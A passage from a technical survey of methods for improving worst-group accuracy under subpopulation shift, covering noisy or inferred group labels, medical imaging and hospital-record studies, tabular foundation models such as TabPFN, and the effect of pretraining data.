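The discussion so far has assumed correct group labels. Inferred groups contain errors, and even a fairly accurate detector can leave a rare group far from balanced.

Suppose a detector finds 80% of the 1,387 blond men in CelebA's training set and wrongly flags 5% of the 22,880 blond women. It flags 1,110 men and 1,144 women, so the flagged set is 49% men. The remaining 22,013 images include 277 men, or 1.3%. Balancing gives each set half of the class's weight, so the men's share is

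$$\tfrac12(0.49+0.013)\approx 25\%.$$

This is well above the original 5.7% but only half of the intended 50%. Other error rates give different results:

| Men found | Women wrongly flagged | Men in the flagged set | Men's share after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 49% | 25% |
| 100% | 5% | 55% | 27% |
| 80% | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Flagging fewer women by mistake helps a great deal, because there are 16 times as many women as men, whereas finding the remaining men barely helps.

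Giving the flagged set more than half of the weight raises the men's share, which reaches 44% when the set gets 90%. But the 1,144 wrongly flagged women then account for about four fifths of the women's weight, and they are probably not typical blond women. JTT's upweighting factor controls this trade-off, which helps explain why it needs tuning.

### Noisy group labels

Human annotators also make mistakes. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, study what happens when each attribute label is flipped with probability $p$. They assume two equally common classes, each with a rare group that makes up a share $\pi_0$ of all the data. According to the noisy labels, the share of each rare group is

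$$\tilde\pi=(1-p)\,\pi_0+p\big(\tfrac12-\pi_0\big),$$

because mislabelled examples from the common groups inflate it. After subsampling by these labels, its true share is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\pi_0}{4\tilde\pi}+\frac{p\,\pi_0}{4\big(\frac12-\tilde\pi\big)}.$$

With $\pi_0=2\%$ and perfect labels, each rare group reaches the intended share of 25%. The share falls to 11% when 5% of labels are flipped, to 7% when 10% are flipped, and to 4% when 20% are flipped. At $p=\tfrac12$ the labels contain no information and the share is back to 2%.

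Stromberg and colleagues prove that worst-group accuracy falls steadily as $p$ increases until it equals that of ERM, and that the decline is the same for subsampling and reweighting. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, the loss is squared, groups differ only in their means, and the class and the attribute affect the features in unrelated directions.

They then retrained last layers on half of each validation set after flipping some of its attribute labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

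| Labels flipped | CelebA, subsampling | CelebA, reweighting | MultiNLI, subsampling | MultiNLI, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.1 | 86.1 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| 5% | 84.1 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 69.2 |
| 10% | 83.0 | 82.4 | 65.9 | 66.2 |
| 20% | 78.8 | 78.7 | 65.3 | 65.9 |

Subsampling and reweighting decline together as more group labels are flipped. On MultiNLI, flipping a tenth of the labels removed nearly all of the benefit over retraining without balancing, which scored 65.4%. The rarest groups in that dataset make up only 2–3% of their classes, so examples wrongly assigned to them soon outnumber the real members. Accuracy on CelebA fell more slowly, partly because flipped attribute labels leave the classes balanced. Class subsampling alone scored 74.5% there, and group labels added 11.6 points to that when clean and 4.3 points when a fifth were flipped.

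Noise made almost no difference on Waterbirds or CivilComments. The Waterbirds validation set already has evenly split backgrounds, and on CivilComments class balancing alone did as well as group balancing.

Stromberg and colleagues also propose a method, RAD-UW, that ignores attribute labels in training. It fits a linear classifier with a penalty strong enough that the classifier should learn only the spurious cue, then retrains the last layer with extra weight on the examples that classifier got wrong. RAD-UW scored 83.5% on CelebA and 68.5% on MultiNLI. According to the abstract, it beats label-based methods on several datasets with as little as 5% noise. On these two datasets, however, the better label-based method was still slightly ahead at 5%, and RAD-UW led only from 10%. The researchers tuned every method on clean group labels, so the experiment does not cover cases where the validation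 labels are noisy too.

Random flips may also do less harm than an algorithm's errors, which can fall on particular kinds of example. Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *BARACK*, train a classifier to predict group labels from a few labelled examples, then run Group DRO on the predictions. If the classifier's error rate is at most $r$ on every group, the rarest group's share is $q$ and there are $n$ examples, they prove that the worst-group loss exceeds the best achievable by at most about

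$$\frac{r}{q}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{qn}},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Dividing by $q$ makes this a weak guarantee for rare groups. On CelebA, $r$ was about 14% and $q$ is 0.85%, so the first term is about 17, too large to guarantee anything useful.

The method did much better than the bound suggests. With 32 labelled images per group for training and another 32 for validation, it reached 83.8% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with 39.7% for ERM and 89.3% for Group DRO with all the labels. To see why, Sohoni and colleagues replaced the classifier's errors with random ones at the same rates for each group. Worst-group accuracy was usually similar, so the real errors seem to have affected it much as random ones would.

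This result may not carry over to JTT or EIIL. BARACK's classifier learns the attribute from labelled examples, whereas JTT and EIIL rely on a model's mistakes in predicting the class. The misclassified images are hard to classify, so those from the common group are unlikely to be a random sample of that group.

### Conditions on an inferred split

IRM looks for features that predict the class in the same way in every part of the data, rather than balancing groups. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) derives two conditions that an inferred split must meet for this to work. The derivation assumes that, within each class, the reliable features are independent of the spurious ones.

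They call one condition falsity exposure: a spurious feature that predicts the class must not predict it equally well in every part. Formally, if some function $h$ of the spurious features satisfies

$$P(Y\mid h,g)=P(Y\mid h,g')\quad\text{for all parts } g,g',$$

then it must carry no information about the class, so $P(Y\mid h)=P(Y)$. If a split violates this condition, a spurious feature looks invariant and the learner keeps it.

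The other condition, label balance, requires every part to have the same ratio of classes. Without it, even the right features look unstable, because the same evidence leads to different odds when the class ratios differ. On MultiNLI, the ratio of one class to another was 2.87 in one of EIIL's parts and 0.17 in the other, so the same evidence would lead to odds about 17 times as high in the first part.

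Waterbirds meets both conditions if the split separates birds on matching backgrounds from the rest. It has one spurious attribute, whose relation to the class reverses between the two parts, and waterbirds are equally common in each part. The corresponding split of CelebA fails the label balance condition. Blond people make up 25% of the part with blond women and non-blond men, but only 2% of the part with blond men and non-blond women. Dividing each part by class before running Group DRO, as XRM does, avoids this problem.

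Several spurious features can cause a different failure. Suppose the colour of a digit and a patch in the image both predict its class, but colour predicts it better. A model that uses both follows colour whenever they disagree, so its mistakes are the digits with misleading colours. If colour and patch are independent within each class, the patch predicts the class equally well among the mistakes and the correct answers, so invariant learning removes colour but keeps the patch.

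Chen and colleagues built such a dataset, on which a classifier using only shape would score 75%. When they selected models on validation data that resembled the training data, ERM and EIIL with IRM both scored 50.6%, while their method, SCILL, scored 62.5%. SCILL divides the data into parts within which the reference model's prediction gives no information about the class, then reweights the classes to equalise their ratio.

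Other versions of the experiment tested the conditions separately, this time selecting models on data that resembled the test set. Parts based on the true spurious features gave 70.2% accuracy, while a perfect split into majority and minority examples gave 63.9%. Unbalancing the classes in the former reduced accuracy to 59.4%. Both conditions therefore matter on this dataset, which its creators designed to show the problem. SCILL's guarantee also keeps EIIL's main requirement, that the reference model use only spurious features.

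### What the benchmark successes assume

On the coloured digits where XRM failed, the reliable feature could not be identified from pooled data. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that this problem is general, because a different process with different invariant features could have produced the same pooled distribution.

Methods that succeed on benchmarks must get the missing information from elsewhere. For EIIL, LfF and JTT, it comes from the assumption that the first model learns mainly the spurious feature. This assumption suits benchmarks whose spurious attribute is easy to learn. In Lin and colleagues' experiments with coloured digits, EIIL scored 67.2% when shape was the reliable feature and 17.8% when colour was. IRM, which received the true environments, scored 66.4% and 84.7% in the same two settings.

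Standard benchmarks also tend to have one recorded attribute that accounts for most of the failure. Splitting the data once, by whether the model classified each example correctly, can expose one such attribute, but Chen and colleagues' example shows that it can miss another. A benchmark that measures accuracy only on the recorded groups would not reveal the missed attribute.

Additional data can replace these assumptions. ZIN infers environments from information such as the time or place of a photograph. This information must not help predict the class once the invariant features are known, but it must reveal variation in every spurious feature. In a test on CelebA, the task was to recognise smiling, with gender as the spurious attribute. With seven other annotations, such as youth and eyeglasses, ZIN had a worst-case test accuracy of 67.3%, compared with 47.6% for ERM and 50.5% for EIIL.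 With only one annotation, it did no better than ERM. One of the seven annotations, high cheekbones, may partly result from smiling and so may violate the first requirement.

On the standard benchmarks, the extra information usually comes from the validation set, either from its group labels or, on Waterbirds, from its even split of backgrounds. Liu and colleagues include group-labelled validation data in their definition of the problem. If the validation data have no group labels and are as skewed as the training data, most of these methods can rely only on the assumption that the feature a network learns most easily is the wrong one.

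## Studies on medical records, tables and large pretrained models

In medicine, the easiest feature to learn is often useful. Age, for example, is easy to read from a record, and a model that predicts death in hospital would be worse if it ignored age. In a Stanford cohort of 212,140 hospital patients, 4.1% of those aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, compared with 0.7% of those under 30.

Medical studies also tend to define groups differently, usually dividing patients by an attribute alone, such as age or sex, rather than by attribute and diagnosis together. Below, a "patient subgroup" means everyone who shares an attribute value, whether sick or healthy.

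### Eleven methods on medical images

*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared ERM with ten other methods on ten medical image datasets, including chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of skin. Pairing each dataset with up to three attributes gave 18 comparisons. The researchers gave each method 20 tuning runs per comparison and used subgroup labels on validation data to choose every model, including ERM's.

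Their main score was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The table shows AUC on the subgroup where the model did worst, averaged over the 18 comparisons.

| Method | Subgroup labels in training | Mean worst-subgroup AUC | Comparisons won against ERM | Average rank of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 78.8 | – | 5.1 |
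| Resampling to equal subgroups | Yes | 76.7 | 5 of 18 | 6.1 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 78.2 | 8 of 18 | 5.7 |
| SWAD | No | 80.7 | 14 of 18 | 2.8 |

SWAD averages the network's parameters over many points in training and uses no attribute labels.

Zong and colleagues found no method significantly better than ERM, but their test can't rule out a modest benefit. With 11 methods and 18 comparisons, average ranks must differ by about 3.6 places to be significant. To beat ERM by that much, a method would have needed an average rank of about 1.6, which means finishing first most of the time. The averages are more informative about group labels, since both methods in the table that trained with these labels did slightly worse than ERM.

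Most of resampling's deficit comes from dividing the two chest X-ray datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, by age, where it lost 17 points on one and 10 on the other. These figures look doubtful, because the best age subgroup on CheXpert is listed at 80.0 while the overall AUC is 86.6. Without these two comparisons, the deficit shrinks from 2.2 points to 0.7.

Results on the small datasets are also very noisy. On a set of 550 brain scans, Group DRO did 20 points worse than ERM when patients were grouped by age, but 12 points better when the same patients were grouped by sex. On the two large X-ray datasets, grouped by sex or race, it did 0.6 to 1.9 points worse than ERM.

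### Why the medical results differ from SubpopBench

In SubpopBench, Group DRO with full labels beat ERM by 5.5 points on MIMIC-CXR. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of metric. AUC within a subgroup depends only on how the model ranks that subgroup's members against each other. If a model adds the same amount to the risk score of every patient over 60, more healthy older patients get false alarms and accuracy on that group falls, but the ranking within the group and its AUC don't change.

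The same would happen on Waterbirds. A network that lowers the waterbird score of every bird on a land background will miss many waterbirds there, yet it may still rank them above the landbirds on that background. AUC on each background could then be nearly perfect, and would not reflect the failure that group balancing repairs or the improvement that Seo and Han got on CelebA by moving a threshold. It is closer to a measure of feature quality, which specialised methods hardly improve, according to Izmailov and colleagues.

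AUC is a reasonable score if a hospital can set a separate threshold for each subgroup, but accuracy on each group matters more if it has to use one threshold for everyone.

The definition of the groups matters too. Let $a$ be an attribute that the model can read from the input $x$, and give each patient a weight $w(a)$ that depends on the attribute alone. The best prediction under the weighted data is

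$$P_w(y\mid x,a)=\frac{w(a)\,P(y\mid x,a)}{\sum_{y'}w(a)\,P(y'\mid x,a)}=P(y\mid x,a).$$

Making older patients count twice as much doesn't change the best prediction for any of them, because the weight is the same for every class and cancels. A sufficiently flexible model with enough data would therefore learn the same predictions with or without the weight. If the weight also depends on the class, as in Waterbirds, it doesn't cancel, and the best prediction changes. So balancing patient subgroups can help only when the model is too limited, or there is too little data, for it to predict well for every subgroup at once.

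As on the standard datasets, selecting models by worst-subgroup performance improved that performance, but the gain was much smaller. Choosing ERM models by worst-subgroup AUC instead of overall AUC raised worst-subgroup AUC by 1.1 points on average. The corresponding gain in Idrissi and colleagues' experiment was 15.6 points of accuracy.

Zong and colleagues also tested models on images from a different source, such as another hospital's X-rays. Group DRO's average rank worsened to 8.3, while ERM's was 3.9 and SWAD's was 1.8, so what Group DRO learned about subgroups at one site did not help at the other.

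### Hospital records

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied health records in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*. They predicted death in hospital, long stays and readmission within 30 days for the Stanford cohort, and death in intensive care for patients in two other databases. They divided patients by age, sex, or race and ethnicity.

Their baseline was ERM trained on all patients and chosen by average validation loss, so it was fully label-free. The alternatives used subgroup labels in several ways:

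- training a separate model for each subgroup
- sampling subgroups equally
- choosing the model by its worst subgroup
- five versions of Group DRO

With few exceptions, the alternatives did not improve on the ERM baseline, either for the worst subgroup or for the others. The label gap was therefore close to zero, even though some of the alternatives used group labels for both training and validation. Label-free ERM compared much better with the alternatives here than on Waterbirds or CelebA.

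The baseline left room for improvement in predicting death in hospital. Its AUC was 0.83 overall but ranged from 0.73 in the youngest and oldest subgroups to 0.89 for patients aged 30 to 45. The exceptions mostly concerned calibration error, the average difference between predicted risk and the observed rate. Equal sampling by race and ethnicity reduced this error for Black patients from 0.0065 to 0.0030, a drop of 0.0035 (95% confidence interval 0.0005 to 0.0089). Choosing models by worst-subgroup AUC raised the overall AUC by about 0.007 but did not raise the AUC of the worst subgroup.

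With patients divided by age, Group DRO made predictions worse, particularly for younger patients. Differences in death rates suggest why. If a model knows only that a share $p$ of a subgroup dies, its best achievable cross-entropy loss is

$$H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

This baseline is 0.17 for patients aged 75 to 90 and 0.04 for those under 30. Group DRO therefore initially puts more weight on the oldest patients because more of them die, regardless of how well the model serves them. Pfohl and colleagues tried subtracting the baseline from each subgroup's loss, which did the least damage of the five versions. Waterbirds doesn't have this problem because each group contains only one class, so its loss can fall close to zero.

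Some subgroups also contain few deaths. The 24,638 patients under 30 include only about 170 deaths, before the data are split into training and test sets. Weighting those deaths more heavily adds no information. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that better results for patient subgroups may require more data or less noisy prediction problems. Pan and colleagues similarly argue for collecting data by group.

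### Are the annotated groups the right standard?

Group labels appear to help on MIMIC-CXR X-rays when researchers divide the images by class and attribute, but not when they divide them by attribute alone. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested coarse, fine, intersecting and noisy group definitions on image and text tasks. Some definitions produced a worse model than no correction. In some cases, the best way to improve results for one set of groups was to train with a different set.

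A gap in accuracy between men and women may come from something else that differs between them, such as the type of scanner. Labels for the scanner would then be more useful than labels for sex, so the gap alone is not enough reason to balance a training set by sex. Zong and colleagues list several such causes in medical images, including label errors, differences in how common a disease is, and cases that are harder to diagnose in some patients. They suggest that SWAD did well because it doesn't assume any particular cause.

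This makes the label gap harder to interpret, because it treats the annotated groups as the target. A label-free method scores no better for finding a different and more harmful weakness. But annotated groups often matter for their own sake. A hospital may need to know that its model works for Black patients, whatever causes the errors, and it needs labels to check this even if they don't help in training.

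### When the relation between inputs and label changes

Subpopulation shift leaves the examples within each group unchanged. Tabular data, such as census or bank records, often break this assumption. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), which introduced the WhyShift benchmark, found that the relation between inputs and label often changes from one place to another.

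Suppose 60% of nurses and 60% of carpenters in one state earn more than $50,000, while in another state the figures are 70% and 40%. Balancing the classes multiplies the odds of a high income by the same factor for both occupations, so it can't raise one figure and lower the other. Balancing the occupations changes the proportions of nurses and carpenters but leaves both figures at 60%. Balancing all four combinations of occupation and income sets both figures to 50%. Some set of weights would give 70% and 40%, but finding it requires data from the second state. If the difference between the states depends on something the table doesn't record, such as local wages, the weights that work for the second state won't work for a third.

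Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, found that across many such shifts, a model's accuracy on its original domain and the change in class frequencies together explained 99% of the variance in its accuracy on the new domain. Robust training can therefore add little except through those two factors. The result concerns average accuracy, though, and a method could raise worst-group accuracy without changing the average much.

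### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on many tables. TabPFN, a leading example, takes a new task's labelled training table and a new row as input, and predicts the row's class in one pass without further training. It compares the new row with every training row, gives training row $i$ an attention weight $\alpha_i$, and sets the probability of each class to the total weight on training rows of that class.

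When a tabular foundation model makes a prediction for a row from a rare group, it has few training rows from that group to attend to. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) simulated four groups, two of which made up 90% of the training table. A typical row from a common group put 97% of its attention on its own group, while a typical row from a rare group put only 23% there. Worst-group accuracy was about 31%, and mean accuracy across the groups was 66%.

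Their method, DR-TFM, changes the attention and leaves the rest of the model alone:

1. Compute TabPFN's features for every training row.
2. Within each class, cluster the rows by these features. The number of clusters per class, chosen without group labels, was always two.
3. Treat the clusters as groups and run Group DRO, training only a small network that rescales the new row's features before the comparison. It has 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model.
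4. Keep the version with the highest accuracy on the worst cluster in the validation data.

No step uses true group labels. In the simulation, the share of attention on a rare row's own group rose from 23% to 56%.

Kim and colleagues then tested the method on five tables covering income, bank marketing, loan defaults, online shopping and taxi rides. They also predicted income from US census records, either within one state or in a state absent from training. The scores are worst-group accuracies averaged over the recorded attributes.

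| Method | True group labels | Five tables | Income, same state | Income, new state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | No | 47.9 | 66.8 | 64.2 |
| TabPFN fine-tuned with class weights | No | 48.4 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| JTT | No | 47.2 | 62.3 | 59.0 |
| EIIL | No | 38.8 | 62.5 | 59.9 |
| DR-TFM, estimated groups | No | 72.6 | 71.1 | 68.3 |
| DR-TFM, true groups | Yes | 73.7 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 71.8 | 78.0 | 76.0 |
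| Balanced context | Yes | 72.0 | 76.1 | 76.2 |

DR-TFM's label gap is 1.1 points on the five tables, but on the census data it is 6.2 points within a state and 8.6 across states. In Massachusetts, using the estimated groups lowered worst-group accuracy from 77.0% to 70.9%, while using the true groups raised it to 79.3%. Kim and colleagues suggest that for models trained in Massachusetts and tested in Michigan, the clusters may similarly not match the race and sex groups used for testing.

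Class imbalance may explain some of the large gain on the five tables. For example, about 85% of the online shopping sessions end without a purchase. Because DR-TFM forms its clusters within each class, Group DRO can shift weight to the rarer class even if the clusters are unrelated to the attributes. Fine-tuning with class weights barely helped, but this may not rule out the explanation, because ordinary fine-tuning also changed the average by only 0.1 points and the procedure may have hardly altered the model. None of the paper's 30 baselines simply moves TabPFN's threshold to treat the classes equally. On CelebA, adjusting the threshold this way gave most of the benefit of specialised methods.

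"Balanced context" is the simplest method in the table that uses group labels. Without training any model, it gives TabICL, a similar model, training rows in which every group is equally common. It came within 2 points of the best method in each column, so here too simple balancing does about as well as specialised methods when group labels are available.

Methods that use a model's mistakes did poorly. The JTT and EIIL scores come from an earlier paper and use a different kind of network, so they are not a controlled comparison with DR-TFM. But Kim and colleagues also adapted TabPFN by giving more weight to rows with a high loss, without forming clusters, and every setting they tried did worse than training on the average loss. In a table of loan defaults, many of the high-loss rows probably describe people whose behaviour the columns don't predict.

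### How much pretraining changes

Image networks usually start from weights learned on a large collection of other images. Yang and colleagues varied these starting weights on three SubpopBench datasets. The table shows worst-group accuracy for a vision transformer without group labels. Here, DFR balances the classes.

| Pretraining data | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, DFR | CheXpert, ERM | CheXpert, DFR |
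|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, 1.2 million images | 49.4 | 81.2 | 40.4 | 71.5 |
| ImageNet-21K, 14 million images | 69.9 | 88.9 | 47.5 | 71.3 |
| SWAG, 3.6 billion Instagram images with hashtags | 82.7 | 88.6 | 52.5 | 71.3 |
| OpenAI's CLIP, 400 million images with text | 26.5 | 77.4 | 42.2 | 70.4 |
| CLIP on LAION-2B, 2.3 billion images with text | 45.2 | 78.4 | 49.2 | 69.7 |

On Waterbirds, switching from ImageNet-1K to SWAG pretraining raised ERM's score by 33.3 points, more than the 28.9-point gap between Group DRO with full group labels and JTT with none in Liu and colleagues' results. However, the ImageNet-1K starting score was unusually low. A ResNet-50 also pretrained on ImageNet-1K scored 67.0%, 15.7 points below the SWAG model.

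Group labels on the validation set made much less difference to these networks. They raised ERM's score by 1.8 points with ImageNet-1K and did not raise it with the two larger image collections. Better pretraining also left other methods less room to improve on ERM. DFR beat ERM by 31.8 points with ImageNet-1K but by only 5.9 with SWAG, and even that smaller gain depends on the even split of backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set.

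On CheXpert, SWAG raised ERM's score by 12.1 points, and refitting the last layer with balanced classes added another 18.8. DFR scored about 71% whichever of the three image collections was used for pretraining. Pretraining on more photographs can make a bird easier to recognise on any background, but it doesn't correct the imbalance in a hospital's training set that has nine times as many images of one class as of the other. There was still little evidence on models pretrained on medical images in 2024, when *FairMedFM* described work on measuring and reducing their unfairness as being in its infancy.

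More pretraining data does not guarantee a better score. CLIP learns by matching images with text. Its LAION-2B version was pretrained on about two thousand times as many images as ImageNet-1K contains, but it did worse on Waterbirds than a model pretrained on ImageNet-1K. Refitting the last layer raised its score from 45.2% to 78.4%, so the features were not the main problem. These scores are also either noisy or very sensitive to how the models are selected. When Yang and colleagues used group labels to select them, the score of OpenAI's CLIP rose from 26.5% to 40.4%, while that of the LAION-2B version fell from 45.2% to 39.6%.

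For text models, Yang and colleagues found no benefit from more pretraining data. On CivilComments without group labels, ERM scored 65.6% with BERT, 61.0% with RoBERTa and 14.7% with GPT-2. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on far more text. Refitting the last layer with group labels raised the scores to 69.7% for BERT, 68.2% for RoBERTa and 51.9% for GPT-2. These models date from 2018 and 2019 and are much smaller than current ones, so their ranking is a poor guide to how today's language models would perform.

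The newest tabular models hardly improve worst-group accuracy on their own. On the five tables in Kim and colleagues' study, six of these models scored between 47.5% and 49.3% without adaptation, compared with 46.0% for XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees. A likely reason is that pretraining adds less information about rare groups in tables than in images. Billions of photographs probably include some of ducks on grass, but TabPFN was pretrained on synthetic tables, so its only information about a bank's customers comes from the training table, where the rare groups are still rare.
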